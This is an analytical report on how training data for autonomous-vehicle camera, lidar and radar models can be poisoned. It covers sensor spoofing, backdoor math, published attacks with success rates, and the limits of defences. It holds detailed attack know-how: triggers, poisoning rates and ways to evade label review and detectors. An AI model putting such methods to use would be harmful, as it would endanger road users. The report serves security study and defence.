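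The car's computer then gives each reading a time stamp. Many cars set their clock by GNSS, so a false satellite signal can shift the time as well as the position. Anyone who controls the car's software can also shift the time stamps, and an overloaded processor can shift them without any attack. A camera image with a late stamp is paired with lidar and position data recorded further down the road.

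Next, software uses the stored calibration to place the lidar points and radar echoes on the camera image. An owner or a workshop with access to the settings can change the calibration values. A knock to the camera can also make the values wrong without changing them. The displaced points look the same whether someone changed the values or the camera was knocked.

The hard braking then triggers one of the car's rules for selecting clips, so the car saves the seconds around the event and, in a central programme, uploads them. An attacker who knows the rule can stage an event that satisfies it. Attackers can also reach the data through the servers. *Securing automotive data flow*, by Wu, Fung and colleagues, describes a flaw that researchers found in Subaru's connected-car service in 2024, which exposed a year of location data and allowed remote control of cars until Subaru fixed it. An intruder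 with similar access to a collection server could delete or replace clips. Full storage and lost connections also remove clips, mostly from areas with poor coverage.

Once a clip is labelled, it is ready for training. In federated learning, selection, labelling and training all take place in the car, so anyone who controls the car's software controls all three steps. A bug that loads the wrong label file could produce an update as strange as an attacker's.

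### Where the labels come from

Labelling a whole fleet's recordings in detail by hand would take too long. Annotators spent 4.6 hours per image on the MUSES recordings. At that rate, one person would need 16,560 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to label a two-minute clip recorded at 30 frames a second. Annotators therefore label selected frames and often draw only boxes around objects. A careless or bribed annotator can mislabel a cyclist, and honest annotators can disagree about whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist.

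A larger model can do most of the labelling. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021) reports that Tesla was building an automatic labelling system because its many human labellers could not keep up. The system worked on clips that combined video with inertial and GPS data. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes the labelling networks as very large and too slow to run in the cars.

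The labelling model works after the event, so it can use the frames that follow. If a false obstacle appears for a fifth of a second and the car then drives through the spot, the model can use those later frames to leave the obstacle out of the labels. But one model labels clips from the whole fleet, so a scene that causes an error gets the same wrong label every time. The model is also trained on data of its own. Electrek (2021) quotes Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, on the large, clean labelled dataset of more than 100,000 items behind this work. Someone who corrupted such a dataset could influence labels across a fleet without touching a car.

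Another sensor can supply the label. According to Dynamically Typed, Tesla used radar readings to label camera images. In the cyclist example, the radar would supply the distance, and the model would learn to estimate it from the picture. If the radar reports 30 metres when the cyclist is 10 metres away, the label is wrong even though nobody has altered the picture.

When a model learns by copying human driving, the driver's actions are the labels, so a tired driver who brakes late supplies a poor label. An attacker can also corrupt the data deliberately. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), which studied models that learn this way, found that corrupting about 2.3% of the training data was enough to create a strong backdoor. If 10,000 cars contributed equally to a pool, an attacker would need about 230 of them to reach that share, or fewer if the selection rules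 favoured the attacker's clips.

### How an attacker deceives a sensor

GNSS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the civilian ones is public, so a nearby transmitter can send imitations that cause a receiver to calculate a false position, a false time or both. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* describes daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres near the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East, which users often fail to notice. A car in such a region can record false positions even if the imitations are not aimed at cars.

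Radar and lidar measure distance from the delay of an echo, which an attacker can imitate. Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, tested this against the radar of an automated car built from a Lincoln MKZ. Their roadside equipment returned copies of the radar's signal after a chosen delay, which made the car detect obstacles that did not exist. It could also shift the apparent position of a real obstacle. In their scenarios, the false readings made the car stop unnecessarily, brake hard or change lanes. The researchers knew the type of radar beforehand but had no access to the car's hardware or software. Lidar can be spoofed in the same way with light pulses, which appear in the point cloud as surfaces that are not there.

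An attacker usually fools an ordinary camera by changing what is in front of it. Gupta and Passerone (2026) collect examples in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, including images on electronic displays that cars mistook for real pedestrians and reflected light that led a classifier to read a 30 km/h sign as 80. Ordinary shadows can also confuse sign recognition. Unlike a radar recording with a false echo, the resulting picture is an accurate record of the street, so a person who labels it can often see what happened. This makes pictures easier to check than radar or GNSS data.

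### Messages that carry no proof

Bosch introduced the CAN bus in 1986 and designed it on the assumption that every unit on the network is genuine. Each message includes a checksum, which reveals transmission errors but not forgery, because any device can calculate a valid one. Attackers can get in through the diagnostic port, Bluetooth or the car's mobile connection. Wu and colleagues recall that the attackers of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 reached the bus remotely. If a device on the bus sends wheel speeds under the brake controller's identifier, the log holds true and false values under that identifier, and nothing in the messages shows which are false. A failing control unit that keeps sending old values can leave a similar trace.

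Safety messages between vehicles normally carry a digital signature, which proves that the sender holds a valid certificate and that nobody altered the message in transit. The position in the message comes from the sender's receiver. A car with a spoofed receiver therefore signs and broadcasts a false position, and an owner who has altered the car's software can make it broadcast any position. Other vehicles in range may store the message as a record of real traffic.

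### The drive and the record

A false reading can endanger a drive without affecting any model. If a false radar echo makes a car brake on an empty road, the clip enters the training data only if a rule saves it. Its effect then depends on the label. If an annotator marks the road as empty, the clip teaches the model to ignore such echoes. If the label accepts the obstacle or treats the braking as correct, the clip teaches the model to brake when nothing is there.

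The share of false readings that do harm is the product of the chances of passing each step. If a car stores one false reading in ten, the selection rules pick one in twenty of those, and a quarter of the selected readings get a misleading label, then one false reading in 800 becomes a harmful training example. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why attacking one car on the road is a poor way to poison a model unless the attacker can raise the chances at some step.

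Some false readings, such as a small constant position error, distort training without affecting how the vehicle drives during recording. Correct labels do not always prevent this, because a model can learn from anything in the image that regularly appears with the label.

### Fleets that keep surprising events

Selection is the step an attacker can influence most easily, because the rules favour rare events and an attacker can cause one. If one minute of driving in a thousand contains hard braking, and false echoes cause one emergency stop in every million minutes, about one in a thousand clips saved for hard braking would show a false stop, compared with one in a million clips chosen at random.

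A rule that saves clips in which camera and radar disagree will also tend to save those in which somebody deceived only one of them. Tesla's fleet had 221 hand-written triggers in 2021, according to Dynamically Typed. The company also ran models silently in customers' cars and used their predictions to refine the triggers.

Waymo (2026) uses a model it calls a critic to find undesirable driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the critic's feedback as an input to both evaluation and training. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an unofficial summary, adds that Waymo uses flagged events to generate improved alternative behaviour, which it adds to the training data and tests in simulation before release. If a false echo caused the flagged event and the log still lists the obstacle as real, the improved behaviour would be a response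 to an obstacle that never existed.

Concentrating unusual events can also weaken defences against poisoning. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned. They are therefore poorly suited to continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another from new data. A carmaker that retrained every week on that week's unusual clips would have a similar problem, because one coordinated campaign could supply a large part of the clips for one kind of event.

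On the other hand, unusual clips get more attention, because people can review a thousand emergency stops but not a million minutes of driving. A cluster of unexplained stops at one junction stands out if the clips keep their location. Fleets that keep surprising events are more exposed to attacks that cause surprises, but they can also find those attacks more easily if people review the clips. An attacker can avoid this scrutiny by leaving nothing surprising in the record.

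### "Bait and Switch"

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) designed an attack of this kind in *Bait and Switch*. The attacker controls electronic billboards beside some of a town's traffic lights but has no access to the lights, the car, the dataset or the labels, which honest annotators supply. While cars collect data, each billboard changes its picture in step with the light next to it. The pictures match the labels perfectly, so a classifier can learn to use the billboard as evidence of the light's colour. Once cars are using the trained classifier on the road, the attacker swaps the pictures so that they no longer match the lights.

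The researchers tested the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a classifier in one town with 24 traffic lights, where it identified the colour in 99.57% of test images. In a second town with 37 lights, its accuracy was 65.51%, which gave the operator an ordinary reason to retrain on local data. Clean retraining raised accuracy to 98.25%, even with billboards in the test images. The researchers then retrained the classifier with billboards whose pictures changed with some of the lights, and tested it with the pictures swapped.

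| Lights with billboards in training | Accuracy, test billboards at the same lights | Accuracy, test billboards in other places |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 34% | not applicable |

Three billboards, at 8% of the lights, raised the share of wrong answers from under 2% to 23%. With billboards at every light, the classifier still got about a third of the answers right. It was still using the lights to some extent, because each picture now appeared with a different colour and a model that relied on the billboards alone would have got every answer wrong. With 18 billboards, accuracy at those lights was 74% when the researchers retrained only the last layers, about a fifth of the parameters, and 62% when they retrained the whole network.

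The result comes from a simulator, and the classifier used only camera images. In a system that first crops the image to the traffic light, the classifier's input would include much less of the billboard. The attacker also needs billboards that change in step with the lights for as long as the cars collect data. Within these limits, the study shows that training data can cause a model to make errors even when every sensor works and every label is correct.

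*Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) assumes an attacker who adds poisoned but correctly labelled point clouds directly to a public dataset that a developer later uses. The developer then augments the data, generating extra training examples from existing ones, including the poisoned ones. If each example becomes five, 100 poisoned examples in 10,000 become 500 in 50,000. Their share remains 1% unless the developer augments them more than the others, for instance to enlarge a rare class they belong to.

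*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no reports of poisoning attacks on automated vehicles in the media or in earlier research. This is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a poisoned model's errors can look like ordinary ones.

### Authentication and its limits

Since July 2025, Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has offered a defence against false signals called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Its satellites digitally sign the data they broadcast, and receivers use a public key to check that the data came from Galileo and that nobody changed them. The signature also makes the signals harder to replay, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page by the EU's space agency, EUSPA. By July 2026 receiver makers were building the check into commercial products, according to the European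 GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

Galileo's OSNMA protects the content of a message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance, so a genuine message that arrives late can still produce a wrong position. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) does not guarantee the calculated position and limits the service to uses that do not affect human safety. Two planned Galileo services are meant to authenticate the distance measurement as well. Developers could store the authentication result with each position and discard clips that fail, but this would remove many recordings from the regions with the most interference.

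Control units can authenticate CAN messages with a shared secret key. The sender calculates a short tag from the key, the data and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags do not match. The counter prevents an attacker from reusing an old message. A classic CAN message holds only eight bytes, so a three-byte tag leaves at most five for data. A random guess at a three-byte tag has one chance in 16.8 million of being right. CAN FD, a newer version, holds up to 64 bytes.

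A valid tag proves that the sender had the key, but a control unit with altered software also has the key, and an intact unit will tag whatever value a tampered sensor supplies. A recorder that collects training data by copying all traffic on the bus also stores the messages that the receivers rejected, so it has to log the result of each check as well.

The recorder can also sign each finished clip. If someone later changes a pixel, a time stamp or a position, the signature no longer matches, so changes made on mobile networks, company servers or at labelling firms can be detected. Signing does not reveal that a scene or signal was already false when recorded. Signatures can conflict with privacy measures such as BMW's deletion of vehicle identification numbers, because a key unique to one car identifies that car. If many cars share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one of them can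 sign clips as any of them.

### Plausibility checks

Plausibility checks compare a reading with the laws of motion and with readings from other sensors. If two successive safety messages, sent a tenth of a second apart, give positions for a car that are 40 metres apart, the car would have to be travelling at 400 metres a second, and software can discard the record. Smaller errors are harder to catch. A check that allows for the ordinary drift of inertial sensors will also accept a GNSS position that is 10 metres off. A stricter check would reject genuine recordings that developers need from tunnels and streets between tall buildings.

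Active sensors can also check whether an echo is genuine. Sun and colleagues varied their radar's signal at random so that a spoofer's reply no longer matched it, and identified foreign transmitters by small peculiarities in their signals. They report that the two methods reliably detected their own attacks. Ahmad, Zia and colleagues, in *Machine learning and blockchain technologies for cybersecurity in connected vehicles*, describe a related method in which the radar transmits in random directions and filters out suspicious replies.

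Comparing sensors fails to reveal false readings when an attacker deceives two sensors consistently, as Khan and colleagues did in a simulation. They reviewed 48 studies and list the lack of defences based on consistency between sensors as a gap. Developers who collect data centrally can check a clip against later frames and against recordings by other cars on the same road. A car in a federated fleet can check a clip only against its own records.

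### What the vehicle rules cover

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cybersecurity requirements for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Vehicles must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages they receive, including satellite signals and messages from other vehicles. The wording is weaker for the CAN bus, where measures to detect malicious internal messages "should be considered". The regulation also lists falsified driving data, such as speed and mileage, as a threat. It calls for access control and suggests comparing data from different sources to counter this. Manufacturers must also secure their back-end servers and keep monitoring vehicles after sale.

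The regulation does not mention training data. The threats it lists for servers are attacks on vehicles, interruptions of service and data breaches. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an approval authority could ask about poisoned training data, but the text does not specifically require it to.

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) is a voluntary standard for managing these risks. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the regulation's requirements as closely matching it. The standard lists integrity among the properties to protect and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. It covers series-production vehicles but not prototypes or back-end servers, so it does not cover a central training set on a company's servers. Federated learning keeps the data in the cars, where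 the standard would apply to the training software as part of the vehicle's electronics, but not to the server that combines the updates.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers datasets, including their requirements and verification, data collection in the field, and retraining. It extends two safety standards, one on malfunctions and one on functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. Its table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on vehicle cybersecurity. A manufacturer could therefore make its safety engineers responsible for the quality of datasets and its security engineers responsible for attacks on vehicles, leaving no one responsible for looking for deliberately poisoned data.

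## Poisoned camera, lidar and radar data

Training searches for the parameters that minimise the average error over all examples. Poisoned recordings count toward that average just as clean ones do, so they damage the model through the same calculation that teaches it to recognise cyclists.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a share p of the training examples. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, then has two parts:

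L(θ) = (1 − p) · (average loss on clean examples) + p · (average loss on poisoned examples)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. A clean example pairs a recording with its true label, while a poisoned one pairs a recording that contains the trigger with the answer the attacker wants, such as "empty road" when a car is standing there. In *MOBA*, a study of lidar backdoors, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) write their attack as a sum of two terms, one for each kind of example.

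Poisoned examples can affect a model even when they make up only 1% of its training data, because the clean 99% can outweigh them only where the two conflict, and a rare trigger avoids most conflict. For example, a simplified classifier might decide whether an object is a car or a pedestrian by computing a score from the object's ordinary features and adding a number v if the trigger is present. A score of −4 means a 1.8% probability of a car, and +4 means 98.2%. Before the classifier learns the trigger, v is 0, every pedestrian scores −4 and every car scores +4. One training example in a hundred is a pedestrian with the trigger and the label "car".

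The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the label. It is 0.018 for each clean example and 4.02 for each poisoned one, so the average is 0.99 × 0.018 + 0.01 × 4.02 = 0.058. The poisoned 1% of examples accounts for 69% of the average loss. Raising v from 0 to 8 moves the scores of the triggered pedestrians from −4 to +4 and cuts the average loss to 0.018. The clean examples contain no trigger, so v does not affect their scores or their loss. A test on clean data would give the same accuracy as before.

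Real networks have no separate parameter for the trigger, but their millions of parameters can form a feature that responds to one unusual pattern. If the pattern also appears in clean recordings, those examples weaken the trigger's effect. With ten pedestrians mislabelled as cars and ten correctly labelled ones carrying the same pattern, the classifier does best by giving each a 50% chance of being a car.

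The poisoning rate p also matters, because the push on v is proportional to it. Chaturvedi and colleagues' attack on the lidar detector VoxelNet succeeded 70% of the time when they poisoned 5% of the training data, 90% at 10% and 94% at 15%.

### Why correct labels make the attack harder

In clean-label poisoning, the trigger appears only on examples that truly belong to the attacker's target class, such as cars labelled as cars. The simplified classifier already gives those cars a probability of 98.2%, so learning the trigger would barely improve its predictions. Training pushes an example's score upwards with a strength equal to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. The gap is 0.982 for a mislabelled pedestrian and 0.018 for a correctly labelled car, so the push is 55 times weaker for the car. The attacker therefore has to find a pattern that the model uses more readily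 than the car itself, or blur the car's own features. The billboards in "Bait and Switch" probably worked because their pictures matched the traffic lights every time and were larger and easier to read.

*Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) dates the first backdoor in deep learning to 2017 and the first clean-label attack to 2018. Both targeted classifiers, which assign one label to each input. An object detector's label is a list of boxes, each with a class, a position and a size, so an attacker has more to falsify. Deleting a box teaches the detector to overlook an object, while changing a box's size or class teaches it to misjudge the object.

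### Cameras: a lane detector that turns the wrong way

The first backdoor that researchers tried on a moving vehicle targeted lane detection. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used ordinary roadside objects as the trigger. They inserted the objects into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public dataset, and redrew the lane markings in the wrong direction. They then trained four lane detectors of different designs.

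A lane detector outputs lines rather than classes, so the researchers measured the attack's success as the angle between the directions to the points where the true and predicted lanes lead. A car that steers 20 degrees off course moves about 3.4 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane, for every ten metres it travels. Each figure below is an average over 50 test images that contain the trigger.

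| Lane detector | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned, wrong labels | Poisoned, labels that look right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 23.1° | 26.8° and 34.9° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 25.7° | 21.3° and 22.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 18.5° | 30.3° and 23.3° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 24.0° | 21.5° and 21.3° |

On images without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the unpoisoned ones. The number of poisoned images made little difference. For SCNN, the error was 22.3 degrees with 20 poisoned images and 24.6 degrees with 100.

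The last column gives separate figures for left and right bends from a second attack, which used 200 poisoned images. This attack exploits the way training software shrinks images before the model uses them. Han and colleagues altered full-size images so slightly that they looked unchanged, but the shrunken versions showed a different road with the trigger on it. An annotator checking the full-size image would find its label correct, even though the label is wrong for the shrunken image the model trains on. A developer could see the mismatch by inspecting the shrunken images, but the researchers consider this unlikely because shrinking usually happens inside the training pipeline.

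Han and colleagues also drove two vehicles with poisoned models, a development car from Baidu's Apollo programme and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and hit the trees beside the road. The paper presents the drives in pictures and videos without counting successes and failures, so the drives show that the attack can work outside a dataset but not how often it does.

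Later work on cameras mostly concerns object detectors. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes two backdoors triggered by natural objects, one that floods a detector with false objects and one that makes real objects disappear. In *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the way objects interact in a scene. The attack exploits non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector deletes duplicate boxes for the same object.

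*BadDet+* (2026) identifies blind spots in how earlier studies of object-detection backdoors measured success. It finds data poisoning alone insufficient, even when the poisoning rate of existing attacks is raised substantially. Its own stronger attack relies on a penalty applied during training, which someone who can only add images to a dataset cannot introduce. High success rates against camera detectors therefore need to be interpreted in light of what the attacker controlled.

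### Lidar with altered labels

The first lidar backdoor attack, in 2022, added an object to some training scenes and relabelled the affected vehicles. In 2023, BadLiDet made small changes to the raw point cloud. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) compares the published attacks and finds that nearly all of them need altered labels.

In a paper published at AAAI, a large AI conference, Chaturvedi and colleagues tried to fix a weakness of these attacks. A trigger that an attacker draws into a point cloud on a computer may look different when a real lidar scans the object, because the strength of each echo depends on the surface, distance and angle. They simulated these effects, added the simulated trigger to 15% (about 557) of KITTI's 3,712 training scans, and shrank the boxes in the labels. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and has no access to the developer's model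 or training. To test the attack, they built the object, fixed it to a vehicle and made about 500 outdoor recordings at different distances and angles.

The attack's success rates on three widely used lidar detectors were 93.9% for VoxelNet, 94.0% for SECOND and 90.2% for PointPillars, an average of 92.7%. Average precision stayed at about 90 on normal data but fell to between 0.8 and 9.5 on recordings with the trigger.

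Chaturvedi and colleagues do not report how an unpoisoned detector handled the same recordings, so in principle the object itself could have confused the lidar. Their comparison with two earlier attacks, adapted to the same kind of trigger, makes this unlikely. Detectors trained with those attacks kept an average precision of 71 to 87. Averaged over the three detectors, the success rates were 45% for BadLiDet and 39% for the 2022 attack.

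Chaturvedi and colleagues define the success rate for this attack as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, but several of the published values are whole numbers divided by 49. The 93.87% for VoxelNet is 46/49, and the 79.59% for a weakened version of the attack is 39/49. That pattern fits a count of successes among about 50 cases better than an average shrinkage. If it is a count, sampling error alone gives the VoxelNet result a range of roughly 83% to 98%.

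The results table lists 95.3% on VoxelNet for a second attack, which makes vehicles vanish. This figure may be a drop in average precision rather than a success rate, because the accompanying text calls this attack the harder of the two and reports a fall of more than 95% in average precision.

### Lidar with correct labels

Parsons and Li's Mirage aims to make a detector misclassify pedestrians and cyclists as cars without changing any training labels. The attacker cannot see the victim's detector, so they use a substitute trained on public data and adjust a cluster of extra lidar points until the substitute detects a car wherever the cluster appears. They then add the cluster to correctly labelled cars in the victim's training data.

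In the main experiment, Parsons and Li poisoned 16 of 3,260 KITTI scans (0.5%) and used them to continue training a published version of PointPillars. They then added the cluster to a pedestrian in 100 test scans and to a cyclist in another 100. A test counted as a success if the detector no longer reported the person and reported a car within three metres, with a confidence of at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened for 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists, an average of 73%.

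The control was a cluster of the same size with its points at random positions, used the same way in training and testing. It succeeded in 42% of cases, so the optimisation clearly helped. But the person disappeared from the output in 99% of cases with the optimised cluster and 100% with the random one, so most of the danger to a cyclist came from the added points, whether or not their positions were optimised.

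Parsons and Li give no result for the cluster on a detector that never trained on poisoned scans. They had optimised it to make one detector report a car, so it might fool another detector without any poisoning, as in an attack on a model that is already trained. In a further experiment with 360 combinations of settings, success rose with the poisoning rate up to about 5 to 10%, so training on poisoned scans evidently adds something, but how much it adds with only 16 scans remains unclear.

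The poisoning's effect on normal performance is equally unclear. Average precision on clean data fell from 63.6 to 57.5 with the optimised cluster, and by slightly more with the random one. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the extra round of training, but that round included poisoned scans in both cases, and only a run with the same extra training on clean data could confirm their explanation. They also trained each model only once.

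On the second detector, SECOND, Parsons and Li raised the poisoning rate to 10%, adjusted the cluster and loosened the definition of success to accept a car up to five metres away. The optimised cluster did worse than the random control, succeeding in 47.5% of cases against 56.5%. When they counted only cars that the detector reported with a confidence of at least 0.5, the optimised cluster did better, with 25.5% against 8%. They read this as evidence that optimisation produces more convincing false cars. It also suggests that a stricter confidence threshold would remove many of the false cars, although the detector would still miss the pedestrian.

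Parsons and Li argue that an attacker would need only to place an object where data-collection cars drive past. They have not built the object or tested this claim; they inserted the points into existing scans on a computer. On a real road, the attack would also require the collecting company to keep the affected scans, which it might discard under its selection rules.

### Comparing the results

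| Experiment | Training data poisoned | Labels | What counts as success | Result | Comparison in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, four lane detectors | 0.6 to 2.8% | Wrong | Average error in direction | 18.5° to 25.7° | 0.8° to 3.1° for unpoisoned models |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, three lidar detectors | 15% | Wrong | Proportion by which boxes shrink | 92.7% | 39% and 45% for two earlier attacks |
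| Parsons and Li, PointPillars | 0.5% | Correct | Person missing, car within 3 metres | 73% | 42% for random points |
| Parsons and Li, SECOND | 10% | Correct | Person missing, car within 5 metres | 47.5% | 56.5% for random points |

The table's scores of 92.7 for MOBA and 73 for Mirage don't show that MOBA is the stronger attack, because success is defined differently for each. A detector that shrank every car's box by 90% would score 90% under MOBA's definition and zero under Mirage's, because no person would have turned into a car. MOBA's test used new recordings of a real object, which is harder than adding points to existing scans, but its attacker poisoned thirty times as large a share of the data and could change the labels.

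The last column is more informative about each attack than the success rate. Han and colleagues made the clearest comparison: they tested unpoisoned models on images with the trigger and found almost no error. Chaturvedi and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the object isn't the main cause. For Mirage, it is unclear whether the trigger alone would cause errors.

### Radar

There is little published evidence on poisoned radar data, and the available studies come from outside the automotive field. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) deals with millimetre-wave radar, which covers the frequencies that car radars use, but the task is to recognise a person's activity from their body movements. The attacker swaps the labels of training recordings, either between activities with similar movements or between very different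 ones, and this choice had a large effect on the attack. The study also proposes a defence that withstood these attacks. Other researchers have planted backdoors in the same kind of recogniser.

The radar attacks on vehicles that *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) covers are mainly spoofing rather than poisoning. The poisoning attacks on vehicles that *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* lists involve camera, lidar and position data.

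This shortage of studies is only weak evidence that radar models are safe, because the backdoor loss does not depend on the type of sensor. Radar labels usually come from lidar or camera data, so if a poisoned lidar model labels recordings automatically, the boxes it misses will also be missing from the radar examples, where people can rarely spot the error. However, radar's coarse angular resolution may make it difficult to give an object a distinctive signature. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger.

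### Checking the training data

Label review is the simplest defence. It works well against crude attacks but poorly against small ones. If 15% of the scans have wrong boxes, as in MOBA, a reviewer who checked 100 random scans and had a 50% chance of noticing each error would find at least one more than 99.9% of the time. In Han and colleagues' smallest attack, which had 20 wrong images in 3,626, a reviewer who checked 100 random images and never made a mistake would see no poisoned images 57% of the time. Label review can't detect Mirage because all of its labels are correct.

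Developers can use outlier and activation analysis to look for poisoned examples. They run all training examples through a trained network and compare the activations, the network's internal values, of examples that share a label. Pedestrians with a trigger and the label "car" may form a separate cluster from the real cars, and the developers can then remove that cluster.

In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested more than a dozen of the defences against five attacks on image classifiers, in about 2,800 runs. One defence was Spectral Signatures, a well-known outlier filter. When they used it on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, 41% of images containing the trigger still activated the backdoor when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and 95% did when 20% was poisoned.

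These figures come from images that each show one object. A driving scene contains dozens, and Parsons and Li expect the trace of a small trigger to be hard to detect among them. This is a prediction, because they did not run any defence against Mirage. They also considered filters that remove suspicious clusters of points. Road signs produce strong, compact reflections too, so a simple filter would raise many false alarms, and an aggressive one would delete some of the few points that a distant pedestrian returns.

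Meta-Sift, which screens the data before training, did very well on ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset Abad and colleagues tested. It cut attack success to nearly zero while the classifiers kept an accuracy of 66 to 80%. On CIFAR-100, it left an accuracy of only about 12%. Abad and colleagues used each defence with its default settings, which probably understates what careful tuning could achieve, but a carmaker facing an unknown attack would not know how to tune the defence.

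### Checking the trained model

A developer can also search the trained model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, computes for each class the smallest change that makes the model assign any input to that class. An unusually small change for one class suggests a backdoor. Abad and colleagues ran three such detectors on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors found models poisoned by older attacks but missed those poisoned by Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Mirage applies the principle of Narcissus to lidar.

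Trigger search is also designed for models that sort inputs into classes. Han and colleagues could not apply Neural Cleanse to lane detectors, which have no classes. Parsons and Li see a similar obstacle in object detectors, which output a varying number of boxes.

Developers can try to remove a backdoor without finding it by retraining the model on clean data from a trusted source, which no longer reinforces the feature that responds to the trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) achieved attack success rates above 90% with few poisoned examples and found none of the defences it tried effective. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reported that retraining on clean data greatly weakened backdoors in a range of image classifiers, even when the defender knew nothing about the attack.

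Defenses did worse in the one test on a driving model. Han and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes the neurons that respond least to ordinary images and then retrains the rest. The backdoor survived when they removed few neurons, and removing many made the lane detector inaccurate even on ordinary roads. A filter meant to undo the manipulation of the shrunken images also failed because it left the trigger visible.

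In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the retraining method NAD reduced attack success to 20–33%, but accuracy was three to seven points lower than with the same defence on unpoisoned data. On ImageNet-1K, NAD left the classifiers unusable. Across ten repetitions of one experiment, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, while accuracy on clean data hardly changed. A study that trains each model only once can therefore report attack or defence results that are far from typical.

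Chaturvedi and colleagues did not test any defences against MOBA. The lidar evidence thus includes measurements of attacks but only discussion of defences.

### Defending a model when nobody sees the data

In federated learning, the manufacturer has the model but not the recordings, which rules out some defences altogether.

| Defence | What it needs | Who can run it when recordings stay in the car |
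|---|---|---|
| Label review | Recordings and labels | Software in each car |
| Outlier and activation analysis | Recordings and a trained model | Software in each car |
| Trigger search | The finished model, usually with some clean examples | The manufacturer |
| Retraining on trusted data | The finished model and a trusted dataset | The manufacturer |
| Filtering sensor data on the road | Live sensor data | Each car, for itself |

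The first two checks can catch accidental faults in the cars, such as a displaced camera or a wrong label file. They give little protection against an owner who has altered the car's software, because that owner can switch them off or falsely report that they found nothing.

The manufacturer can still examine the shared model, even if cryptography hides the individual updates. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a finished model, so they would in principle still apply. The screening that succeeded on ImageNet-1K would not, because it needs the dataset. The remaining options are trigger search, which nobody has convincingly adapted to detectors, and retraining on trusted recordings, for instance from the manufacturer's own test vehicles. Those recordings would have to cover enough roads and weather that retraining doesn't erase what the model has learned from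 the fleet. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the search or retraining before each release, since a poisoned car that stays in the fleet can reintroduce the backdoor in the next round, though averaging dilutes its contribution.

### Has anyone poisoned a real vehicle model?

In 2024, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found no known case of a poisoning attack in real traffic. It grades attacks on four levels by how close they come to it. At the first level, researchers attack the kind of algorithm that cars use, but on another task such as face detection. At the second, they attack a driving task, and at the third, they show the effect in a vehicle or on a testbed. At the fourth, the attack has affected a car on the road. Of the poisoning attacks in its table, only the lane-detection backdoor reaches the third level. On the same scale, Mirage would be at the second level. MOBA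 would be between the second and third, because it used a real object and a real lidar but no moving car that relied on the model.

There is some reason to think that poisoning is a laboratory problem. An attack on a finished model has a fixed target, but a poisoner has to predict how a model will turn out after training that someone else controls. A criminal who wants to stop one car has easier ways to do it. Ordinary testing would also catch most poisoning that only makes a model perform worse.

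The finding is from 2024, however, and does not cover later developments. Carmakers have since begun to collect recordings from customers' cars, which gives outsiders a new way to get data into the training set. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* recommends testing every production model for known backdoors, using several methods because none is reliable.

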